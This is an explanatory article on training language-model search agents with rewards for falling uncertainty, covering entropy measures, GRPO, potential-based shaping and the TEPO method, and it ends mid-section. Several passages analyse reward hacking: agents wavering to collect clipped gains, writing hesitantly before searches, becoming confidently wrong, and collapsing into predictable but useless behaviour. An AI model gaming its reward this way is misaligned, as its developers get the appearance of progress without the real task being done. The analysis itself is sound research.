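# Rewarding language-model agents for becoming less uncertain, and what this does to exploration

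## Language-model agents, uncertainty and reward: the background

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model writes text and uses tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a code interpreter. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task many times, a program scores each try, and training makes the behaviour in the better tries more likely. The usual score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Since 2025 several research groups have added another reward, which the agent earns when its uncertainty falls, for example when a search result makes one answer far more probable than the others. This reward can arrive in the middle of a task and seems to describe what a good search does, but a model can also become certain without gaining any information.

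### The agent loop

The loop that these agents run goes back to *ReAct* (2022), in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted a large model to write a thought, take an action, read the resulting observation and repeat. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to run a loop of this kind. One of their test questions asks where the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. The model first writes that it needs the name of the company, then writes a search query between two markers. The surrounding program detects the closing marker, pauses the model, runs the query and pastes the result into the text. The result is an encyclopedia entry that lists Empire Distribution as the company that released a mixtape called "Revenge". The entry covers the mixtape, not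 the single, so the answer relies on the assumption that the same company distributed both. The model then searches for Empire Distribution's location, finds that its headquarters are in San Francisco, and correctly answers "San Francisco, California".

An attempt is one complete run like this, including its reasoning, queries, results and final answer. Papers also call this a "rollout" or "trajectory". The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so to each possible next action.

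### Entropy

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Entropy is a number for how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If each has probability 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the likely token contributes 0.03 and each unlikely one about 0.05, for a total of 0.17 nats. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. The policy entropy is the average entropy over all the tokens that the model writes in its training attempts.

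Entropy measures only how spread out a model's probabilities are. A model that puts a probability of 0.97 on the wrong city has the same entropy, 0.17 nats, as one that puts 0.97 on the right city.

### Outcome rewards and GRPO

An outcome reward depends on whether the final answer or task result is correct. Jin and colleagues used a very simple version, which gives 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference string and 0 otherwise. They applied the training update only to tokens the model had written, excluding text supplied by the search engine. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.431 with that exclusion and 0.343 without it. A standard method that retrieves passages once and adds them to the prompt scored 0.304. The trained model also learned to search more often during training, although it received no reward for searching itself.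 An outcome reward alone can therefore teach a model to look things up, and an uncertainty reward has to improve on that.

Many of these projects use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

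advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A diagram in *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a group with four attempts to answer when a certain Catherine died. Two attempts give the right date, in 1510, and two give a wrong one, in 1995. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each of the others' −0.58. A positive advantage makes every token the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

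### Which step helped?

GRPO's weakness is that it treats every token in an attempt alike, as another transcript from Jin and colleagues illustrates. The question asks who won the season of *The Rap Game* in which a contestant named the rapper Lady Leshurr as an influence. The first search correctly establishes that the contestant appeared in season 2. The second search, for the winner of season 2, returns a page about the winner of a different programme, *Flavor of Love 2*. The model gives that person's name as its answer, expresses no doubt, and scores zero. In a group where other attempts succeeded, GRPO would penalise the good first search as much as the bad final inference.

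*TRACE* (2026) notes that the final reward "does not identify which turns made the answer more or less likely." Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts typical agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

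The final reward provides a useful but noisy signal. Over many attempts, a helpful search turns up more often in the successes than in the failures, so its tokens are reinforced on balance, and Zhang grants that equal credit works tolerably for shorter attempts. Using the signal better seems to improve results. Yin and colleagues had the model cite the turns it relied on, compared the cited turns across right and wrong attempts at the same question, and adjusted the advantages accordingly. Their method needed no reward for correctness beyond the final one. On BrowseComp-Plus, a hard search benchmark, it beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

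Uncertainty rewards take another route to the same goal. An intrinsic reward is one that a program computes from the model's own probabilities instead of from a check on the world, and an uncertainty reward is an intrinsic reward for low or falling uncertainty. Because the probabilities are available at every step, each search can have a score of its own. (The formulas for turning a fall in uncertainty into a score come in the next section.)

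Measuring how much a step contributed would mean going back to the moment before it, substituting a different action, running both versions to the end under the same conditions and comparing the rewards. This takes a lot of computation, and is often impossible when the environment cannot return to an earlier state. A fall in uncertainty is an easier measure to use in place of this comparison, but Zhang warns against treating information gain and causal contribution as one quantity called "credit". In the *Rap Game* attempt, the model may well have become more certain after reading the page about the wrong programme.

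### Two kinds of exploration

"Exploration" has two meanings in this literature that are easily confused. The first is diversity across attempts, where an agent facing the same task many times tries different queries and lines of reasoning. The second is information-seeking within an attempt, where the agent takes actions to find out what it does not yet know.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to separate the number of attempts an agent makes, k, from the number of rounds of tool use it is allowed in each attempt, T. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent needs the director's name before it can search for the nationality. An agent allowed only one search per attempt cannot find the answer without guessing, however many attempts it makes. The paper therefore measures success against both k and T. T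 is only an upper limit, and an agent can use five rounds on the same useless query.

The standard measure for the number of attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers estimate it by running n attempts, counting the successes, c, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this shortcut gives values that are consistently too low.

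Agents with the same accuracy can differ in pass@k. For example, two agents might each get a quarter of their first attempts right. If one has a 25% chance of success on every question, its pass@4 is 0.68. The other repeats itself, so it is always right on a quarter of the questions and always wrong on the rest, and its pass@4 is 0.25. The repetitive agent has also stopped learning under GRPO with an outcome reward, because all the attempts in each group receive the same reward.

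Outcome rewards alone can push a model in this direction. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers but not pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same thing on a larger scale, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

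Those models worked without tools, and results for search agents seem less discouraging. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions of the film-director type, with 64 attempts at each. On a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model, scoring 0.335 against 0.363. Over 64 attempts, it solved 81 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, a difference chance could easily produce, so this is weak evidence for the paper's claim that training widened what the agent can do. The counts of distinct query sequences are more convincing. Over 64 attempts, the base model produced an average of 40.1 different sequences per question and the GRPO-trained agent 45.5. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert transcripts for the same 200 questions produced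 only 14.7.

Reinforcement learning therefore does not automatically reduce diversity, and the effect depends partly on what the training rewards. The loss can be avoided even in mathematics and similar reasoning tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 from a method that adds a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

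Within an attempt, a reward for certainty favours the search for Empire Distribution's headquarters, because the result cuts many candidate cities down to one. Across attempts, it may favour low entropy everywhere, including at the point where the agent chooses what to search for. An agent with very low entropy at that point writes the same query every time, and if that query is bad, all 64 attempts fail. The reward could therefore improve information-seeking while reducing diversity, and the central question about these methods is how much of each effect a given design produces. The agent can also earn the reward more easily by becoming sure without searching. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, use the term "hallucinated confidence" for a model that has become confidently wrong.

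### Where the idea comes from

Reinforcement learning has a long tradition of rewarding uncertainty. An entropy bonus is a term in the training objective that rewards high entropy, to keep the policy from settling on one way of acting before it has tried the alternatives. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that a bonus that is too small does not prevent the policy from settling too early, and one that is too large makes behaviour random. It remains unclear whether the bonus helps language models, since researchers have obtained strong results both with and without it.

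*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of rewarding low entropy to work on classifiers, in particular the entropy minimisation that Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2004. Grandvalet and Bengio were working on semi-supervised learning, in which a few training examples have labels and many do not. Their method penalises the classifier for uncertain predictions on the unlabelled examples, which pushes the boundary between classes out of the regions where examples crowd together. This is sensible if the true classes have gaps between them. If they do not, the classifier becomes more confident in its mistakes. The labelled examples still give it some correct answers to learn from. Training a language model on certainty alone provides none, and He and colleagues find that performance then rises at first and later falls.

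Earlier reinforcement-learning agents often had to explore environments with rare rewards, so researchers also rewarded them for novelty. Yang and colleagues list the usual signals: the agent's prediction errors, disagreement among several predictive models, and information gain, which is high when an observation changes the agent's model of its environment. Novelty is awkward to define for a language model, which can raise its score on some novelty measures by writing incoherent text. Yang and colleagues suggest that confidence may be a more natural signal for a model already trained on vast amounts of text.

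Researchers also used uncertainty to guide language-model agents before anyone used it to train them. In one variant of their method, Yao and colleagues sampled several answers from the model without letting it search, then started the search loop only if the most common answer made up less than half of them. This variant scored 64.6% on a fact-checking benchmark, compared with 60.9% for the search loop alone.

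Researchers in the two traditions still pursue opposite goals. Wang and colleagues report that some groups train models for low entropy because correct responses tend to have less of it, while others reward high entropy because it encourages the model to explore.

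## How a fall in uncertainty is measured and turned into a reward

To reward a search for making an agent less uncertain, a training program measures the agent's uncertainty before and after the search and calculates the reward from the difference. Researchers measure uncertainty in at least four ways, and the same search can reduce it by one measure but not by another. With one common way of turning the difference into a reward, an agent can earn more by changing its mind back and forth than by finding something out.

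### Four measures

The cheapest measure uses the next-token entropies that a model produces anyway as it writes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, average them over a stretch of reasoning r that contains |r| tokens:

H(r) = (1/|r|) Σ Hₜ

Some methods average the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the reasoning just before a tool call and again over the reasoning just after the result arrives, then take the difference. This adds almost no computation, but uncertainty about the next token can differ from uncertainty about the answer. A model may be unsure how to begin a sentence but certain which city it will name, or it may write a fluent paragraph with no idea of the city. Predictable filler also lowers the average. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens, one of which picks a city from four equally likely ones (1.39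 nats), while the other 19 are fully predictable. The average is 0.07 nats. If the model adds 80 predictable tokens, the average drops to 0.014 nats, although the model knows no more about the city than before.

To get at the answer itself, a program can ask the model for it several times and look at how much the replies differ. Different wordings of one answer should count once. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, therefore use a separate model to check whether each of two replies implies the other. "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" do, so they go into one group. Adding up the probabilities of the replies in a group gives the model's belief p(c) in that meaning, and the entropy over meanings is

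H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

This is called semantic entropy, and it takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues sample 12 replies with the retrieved evidence and 12 without it. Checking every pair among 12 replies in both directions takes 132 comparisons. They chose 12 because with that many samples the average error, measured against a reference built from 64 samples, was below 0.02, and more samples reduced it little. Even so, an answer that the model gives with a probability of 0.02 will be absent from 12 replies 78% of the time. A more serious problem, which Hu and colleagues point out, is that semantic entropy also falls when the model settles on a wrong answer.

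A third measure falls between these two in the computation it needs. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that cannot keep everything they have read, so they repeatedly rewrite a short summary of it. After each rewrite, the program asks the model a fixed question about how far the task has progressed and "what information is still needed". The measure is the average token entropy of the reply, so each measurement requires the model to generate one extra short reply. Because the question stays the same, these entropies are easier to compare across different moments than those of the agent's ordinary output.

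The algebra that Liu and colleagues give in support of their probe also exposes its weak point. For a given summary, the entropy of the reply splits into two parts:

H(reply) = H(reply | state) + I(reply; state)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain in the reply if the model knew the true state of the task, since it could still phrase its report in many ways. The second term is the mutual information between the reply and the true state, and it reflects how unsure the model is about that state. Training can reduce the total by reducing either term, so an agent that learned to give the same stock reply every time would bring the total to zero without understanding anything about the task.

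Developers usually have the right answers to their training questions on file, which allows a fourth measure: the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use it to train models on the game Twenty Questions. After each turn t, the program adds a short phrase about whether the secret is the target word and reads off the probability bₜ of that word. The gain from the turn is

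log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, do something similar for search agents, but add up the probabilities of all the accepted answers before taking the logarithm. This requires no sampling because the program only has to score text it already has. Xie and colleagues report that the method adds about 12% to computation, or 16 to 18% to the time per training step. *IG-Search* (2026), which also rewards information gain at each search, reports about 6.4% more training time.

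This fourth measure is only half intrinsic, because the probabilities come from the model but the program needs a label, the reference answer, to select which ones to use. Auzina and colleagues warn that training towards a single reference answer may make outputs less diverse when a task has several good solutions. Because the measure uses a logarithm, a rise in probability from 0.000001 to 0.00001 earns 2.3 nats, the same as a rise from 0.1 to 1, although after the first rise the agent is still very unlikely to give the correct answer.

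### The refuted favourite

The measures can give opposite rewards for the same search. In a made-up example, an agent assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 to four answers, the second of which is right. A search then finds strong evidence against the first answer, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20. The agent now favours the right answer, but its probabilities are more spread out, so the entropy has risen from 0.94 to 1.22 nats. A reward for reducing entropy would penalise this search. A reward based on the log probability of the right answer would be log 5, or about 1.61, because that probability rose fivefold.

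Before the search, the agent could not know which result it would get. Suppose it gave the refutation a 14% chance and expected a result in favour of its favourite the other 86% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then fixes what it would believe in the second case:

| | Before the search | Favourite refuted (14%) | Favourite supported (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
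| Beliefs (rounded) | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.03, 0.08, 0.08 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Fall in entropy | – | −0.28 | +0.23 |
| Gain in log-belief in the right answer | – | +1.61 | −1.05 |

The last two rows have opposite signs in both columns. The realised information gain is the fall in entropy from one actual result, here −0.28 or +0.23. The expected information gain is the average fall over the results the agent thinks possible. The average entropy after the search is 0.14 × 1.22 + 0.86 × 0.71 = 0.78, so the expected gain is 0.94 − 0.78 = 0.16.

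The expected gain is never negative for an agent that updates consistently by Bayes' rule. Its possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to its present belief. In the example, 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.80 gives the original 0.70. If the average were different, the agent could predict the direction of its next update and should already have changed its belief. Entropy is concave, so a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. The present belief is a mixture of the possible future ones, so its entropy is at least as high as their average entropy. Hu and colleagues state this as a proposition and add that the expected gain is zero only if the result has no bearing on the answer.

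The realised gain, by contrast, can be negative. Hu and colleagues explain negative values by noting that language models are imperfect Bayesians and that retrieved documents can mislead. They call the resulting penalty desirable because it discourages searches that confuse the model. This account seems incomplete, because the agent in the table is a perfect Bayesian with sound evidence, and its entropy still rises in the case where it most needed correcting.

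For a well-calibrated agent this does little harm, because the gains outweigh the penalties on average. For an overconfident agent, the penalties can outweigh the gains. With the numbers in the table, the average entropy reward becomes negative once more than about 45% of such searches refute the favourite. Training would then teach the agent to avoid the searches that expose its mistakes. Hu and colleagues instead train with a reward for the rise in belief in the right answer, which does not have this problem.

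### Adding up the gains

Write Uₜ for the uncertainty after step t, whichever measure supplies it, and gₜ = Uₜ₋₁ − Uₜ for the gain from that step. Over an attempt with T steps,

g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T = (U₀ − U₁) + (U₁ − U₂) + … + (U_T₋₁ − U_T) = U₀ − U_T

When the step rewards are added up, each value between the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The sum is therefore the change from the first value to the last, and an agent cannot earn extra by taking a longer route between them.

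The cancellation works only if each step's gain is measured from where the previous step ended. Hu and colleagues prove the identity in their theory, but in training they measure every search against the same baseline, the model's belief without any evidence, so their step rewards do not cancel. The choice of baseline matters for one of their test questions, which asks where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. One search establishes that the band is Buzzcocks, and another that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Together, the two documents produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, which makes sense because neither answers the question alone. If each gain were measured from the previous step, the whole surplus over that sum would be credited to the second search, although the first was just as necessary.

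Auzina and colleagues clip the gains at zero, so a turn that lowers the belief in the right answer earns nothing instead of a negative reward. The effect on the sum takes one line of algebra (this derivation, like the two numerical examples after it, is an illustration and not a published result). Any sum equals its positive terms minus the size of its negative terms, so

sum of clipped gains = total change + sum of the sizes of all losses

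Suppose the log-belief in the right answer goes −3, −2, −3, −2. The gains are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to the real improvement of 1. If negative gains are clipped to zero, the total is 2, and each further dip and recovery of the same size adds another 1, so an agent can increase its reward by wavering.

Random measurement error has the same effect, even without any wavering. If the measured gains are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, unclipped gains average zero, but clipped gains average about 0.2 nats per step. An agent that makes no progress for 20 steps would therefore earn about 4 nats.

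Whether an agent can learn to exploit this depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. Auzina and colleagues compare each turn with the same turn in the group's other attempts. A turn's reward includes the final outcome but not the belief gains of later turns, so a question that lowers the belief gets no credit for the recovery. Its score of zero will also usually be below the group's average, so training discourages the question. Auzina and colleagues also deduct points for redundancy and long games. These protections would be weaker in an algorithm that credits each step with all the rewards that follow it.

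The experimental evidence on negative gains is mixed. Auzina and colleagues found that clipping gave the best and most stable training of the options they compared. Unclipped gains were often large and negative, and could outweigh the outcome reward. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, got worse results with a "history-max" variant, which, judging by its name, rewards the agent only when its log-belief exceeds its previous best. Such a rule would give a reward of 1 for the wavering sequence above, so it closes the loophole. A 7-billion-parameter model got 35.2% of answers exactly right with this variant, compared with 40.9% with plain gains and 37.3% with no step reward. Xie and colleagues think the variant probably discards useful information by ignoring losses. The two groups used different tasks, algorithms and rules, so their results can both be right, but they suggest that a reward rule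 can have problems other than the loophole.

Counting goes further than clipping because it ignores the size of a gain. In one of their two designs, Li and colleagues multiply the score of the final answer by m/n, where n is the number of tool calls and m is the number that lowered the entropy. This protects training from a few extreme values, but it can favor an agent that ends up less certain. If the entropy goes 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 1.8, the agent keeps two thirds of its score despite ending much less certain than it began. If the entropy goes 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 0.1, it keeps only one third, even though it ends almost sure. The fraction also discourages experimenting, since an agent that makes two useful calls and one useless one would have kept its full score by skipping the useless call. Li and colleagues intend something like this, since the design is meant to reduce the number of calls.

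### Paying for a fall or for a low level

Liu and colleagues reward low uncertainty rather than a fall in uncertainty, so an agent that is already certain earns the reward even if it has just learned nothing. After each rewrite of the summary, the agent earns α·σ(−H), where H is the entropy of the reply to the probe, α is a weight, and σ is a function that maps the value into a fixed range. This reward is 0.5α when the entropy is zero and 0.27α when it is 1 nat. A reward for the final outcome is added to it.

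Suppose two agents start at an entropy of 1.4 nats and finish at 0.2 after three steps. The first drops to 0.2 on the first step and stays there. The second is at 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2 after the three steps. A reward for falls in entropy gives each agent a total of 1.2. A reward for low entropy, added up over the steps, is higher for the first agent, whose average entropy is 0.2 compared with 0.8 for the second. The first agent deserves the higher reward if it found the decisive document straight away, but it gets the same reward if it jumped to a conclusion.

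Under GRPO, all the attempts in a group start from the same question and so have the same U₀. Comparing their uncertainty at turn k therefore gives the same differences as comparing how far it has fallen since the start. Rewarding only the latest fall is different, because that reward depends on one step rather than on everything up to that point. Liu and colleagues give each summary the average advantage of its own turn and all later ones, because the later summaries build on it.

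An agent can also exploit a reward for falling uncertainty by raising its uncertainty at the start. Li and colleagues measure the fall from the entropy of the text that the agent writes before calling the tool, and their second design gives the credit for the call to that same text. An agent could in principle learn to write more hesitantly before each search, so that its text afterwards looks certain by comparison. Li and colleagues did not observe this, but their formula allows it.

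The cause of the fall also matters. *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to choose for a user who has not fully explained what they want. The agent can decide by reasoning or ask the user. The paper argues that reasoning often leaves the agent more confident, but asking tends to earn more reward. It proposes letting an agent's total uncertainty fall only through actions that bring in outside information. For a training reward, the simplest equivalent would be to measure uncertainty immediately before and after the tool's result arrives, because a measurement over a whole turn also includes any confidence the agent gained from its own reasoning.

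### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into the wavering problem in the 1990s, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Clipped gains have the same structure because they reward falls in uncertainty without penalising rises.

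Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and showed which form is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For moving from s to s′, the agent earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Riding away from the goal now costs as much as riding back earns. The theorem is that adding F to the original reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward may lead to worse policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

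If the potential is the log-belief in the right answer, or the negative of any of the uncertainty measures, the unclipped gain has exactly this form with γ = 1. Without discounting, the theorem's guarantee applies only if the potential of the final state is zero, as Klassen (2016) states in lecture slides that share the paper's title. The shaping rewards of an attempt add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start) by the summing identity. All attempts at a question share the same start, so if they also share the same end value, they all receive the same total shaping reward and shaping cannot change their ranking.

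Xie and colleagues meet the condition by setting the final potential to zero. In another invented example, an agent whose log-belief goes −3, −2, −3, −2 earns +1, −1, +1 and then +2 when the potential jumps to zero, for a total of 3. A much better agent goes −3, −1, −0.5, −0.1 and earns +2, +0.5, +0.4 and then +0.1, which is also 3. So shaping that satisfies the theorem adds no total reward for becoming certain, and only moves reward earlier, to the steps that brought the progress. A reward equal to the total fall U₀ − U_T does favour ending up certain. This makes certainty a second goal alongside the right answer, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply when the two conflict.

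If shaping doesn't change the goal, its benefit must come from faster or steadier learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied a family of algorithms that learn a value for each action. He showed that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential already included in its value estimates. A good potential therefore has the same effect as starting the agent with better value estimates.

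The theorem allows any potential, but a bad one can do lasting damage in practice. Xie and colleagues normally compute the potential with a frozen copy of the model they are training. When they instead used Llama 3.1 8B to compute it for their 7-billion-parameter agent, the agent's final score fell from 41.7% to 29.0%, below the 37.3% it reached with no shaping. Making the shaping reward too large also hurt one model and removed the benefit for another. The theorem's guarantee covers only optimal policies, which a run of 500 training steps does not reach.

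Ng and colleagues also assumed that the potential stays fixed, but here it comes from a model that changes with training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel when the potential changes over time, provided that each state keeps the value it had when the agent entered it. Xie and colleagues make the terms cancel by refreshing the frozen copy only between batches of attempts, so the potential never changes during an attempt. Refreshing every 200 updates worked best. Never refreshing the copy worked less well, but still better than no shaping.

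The guarantee is harder to preserve when the potential depends on the agent's own behaviour, such as how well it predicts what it will see next. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, notes that the 1999 theorem does not cover such potentials, and that researchers had already found cases where the guarantee fails.

### What GRPO does to the guarantee

GRPO creates two new difficulties. First, correct shaping adds the same number to the total reward of every attempt at a question, and GRPO removes that number when it subtracts the group's mean. Correct shaping therefore has no effect under GRPO if a program sums the step rewards for each attempt. To have an effect, the rewards must go to individual steps. But once the algorithm compares single steps and ignores what comes later, it no longer uses the sums on which the theorem depends.

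The second difficulty comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, with shaping rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, which are tiny compared with the reward of 1 for a right answer. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as in a group where some attempts succeeded. Making the shaping reward ten times smaller leaves these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Wang proves this for any group in which every attempt fails, as long as the shaping reward accounts for most of the differences in their rewards.

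Wang tested the consequences of this with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step the agent predicted features of its next observation and earned 0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φ was the accuracy of the prediction. This rewards predictability rather than certainty about an answer, but it has the same form, a difference between consecutive steps. The total over an attempt could not exceed 0.1, while completing the task earned 10.

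Every ALFWorld run that combined this reward with GRPO's standard normalisation collapsed. The agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, as expected from the algebra. The software also pooled every step from every attempt in a group, up to 200 values, which allows far more extreme advantages than comparing four attempts. Wang measured advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9, where the raw rewards would have given about 0.1.

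Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter agent then completed 51.6% of its tasks, compared with 52.6% for the same setup without the prediction reward, so the reward no longer hurt performance but did not improve it either. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but the agent finished at only 39.6%.

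*IG-Search* presents the same property as an advantage, since its reward still provides a signal when every attempt in a group is wrong and an outcome reward provides none. Both views can be correct, depending on whether the agent can raise the step reward without making progress, because that reward dominates training when the whole group fails. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variability, which no agent can control, success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not reach the same total collapse. It is harder for an agent to raise the probability of an answer it has never seen than to make its surroundings predictable by doing nothing interesting.

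Removing the division may have a drawback, though. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) prove that the division can speed up learning because it adapts the size of the update to each question. In their experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the difference was no longer statistically detectable. Wang found no drawback for agents. In a final evaluation on 140 games, the agent trained without the division or any prediction reward succeeded in 57.9%, compared with an average of 44.1% for three ordinary GRPO runs. Xie and colleagues avoided the issue by using PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of a group comparison. They list the dependence on PPO as a limitation.

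## Rewarding tool calls that are followed by more certain text

Li and colleagues built a training method called TEPO (tool-enhanced entropy-guided policy optimization) on the average next-token entropy of what an agent writes, which takes the least compute of the four measures. TEPO has two alternative rewards, one for making fewer tool calls and one for answering more accurately. In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, they report effects of 72.07% fewer calls and 22.27% better performance. Both effects are much smaller when TEPO is compared with ordinary GRPO.

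### The pilot

TEPO takes the average entropy of the reasoning after the k-th call and subtracts the average entropy of the reasoning before it:

ΔHₖ = H(rₖ) − H(rₖ₋₁)

A negative value means that the agent wrote more certain text after the call. Before training on this number, Li and colleagues tested whether it has anything to do with the quality of a call. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned to use tools by imitating about 54,000 examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Each model made five runs through competition mathematics, questions that need several searches, and "deep search" tasks that need longer hunts for information. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then marked every call as useful or useless. A call was useless if it failed, if its query could not help with the question, or if its result was irrelevant or wrong. These are the average entropy changes,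 in thousandths:

| | Mathematics | Search questions | Deep search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, useful calls | −37.27 | −14.48 | −23.07 |
| Qwen, useless calls | +17.81 | +37.90 | +2.72 |
| Llama, useful calls | −41.03 | +1.38 | −30.29 |
| Llama, useless calls | −0.96 | +32.95 | +2.08 |

The average entropy change is lower for useful calls than for useless ones in all six comparisons, so it does carry information about quality. But Li and colleagues overstate this when they write that useful calls consistently lower entropy. Llama's useful search calls raised entropy slightly on average, and its useless mathematics calls lowered it slightly.

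These results are averages, but a training reward has to work for single calls. The pilot does not report how often the sign of the entropy change agreed with the judge, but the sizes of the falls suggest a lot of overlap between useful and useless calls. Among Qwen's mathematics calls that lowered entropy, the average relative fall after a useless call was 96% as large as after a useful one. For Llama, it was 11% larger after useless calls. The difference was clearer on the search questions, where the falls after useless calls were 70 to 75% as large, but it still did not cleanly separate the two groups.

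The judge may also have made the signal look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini saw the query, the result and the agent's reasoning after the call, and H(rₖ) is computed from that same reasoning. The judge may have been more inclined to call a search useful if the agent then continued fluently and confidently.

The measured entropy also depends on when it is measured. Chen, Dong and Dou (2025), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, ran a trained search agent ten times per question and tracked entropy through each attempt. Entropy rose after a tool result, fluctuated, then dropped sharply before the next call. TEPO averages over all of these stages, so its value depends partly on how long the agent keeps writing. Attempts with lower entropy also tended to contain fewer calls. An agent that learns to write low-entropy text might therefore make fewer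 calls for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

### Two rewards

Both of TEPO's rewards start from the F1 score of the final answer, which measures how much its words overlap with the reference answer's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a full match. The sparse reward, the design from the previous section, multiplies this score by m/n, the share of the n calls that lowered entropy. An attempt with no calls earns its F1 score unchanged. An answer with an F1 of 0.8 therefore earns 0.6 if three of four calls lowered entropy, 0.8 if the agent made no calls, and 0 if its only call raised entropy.

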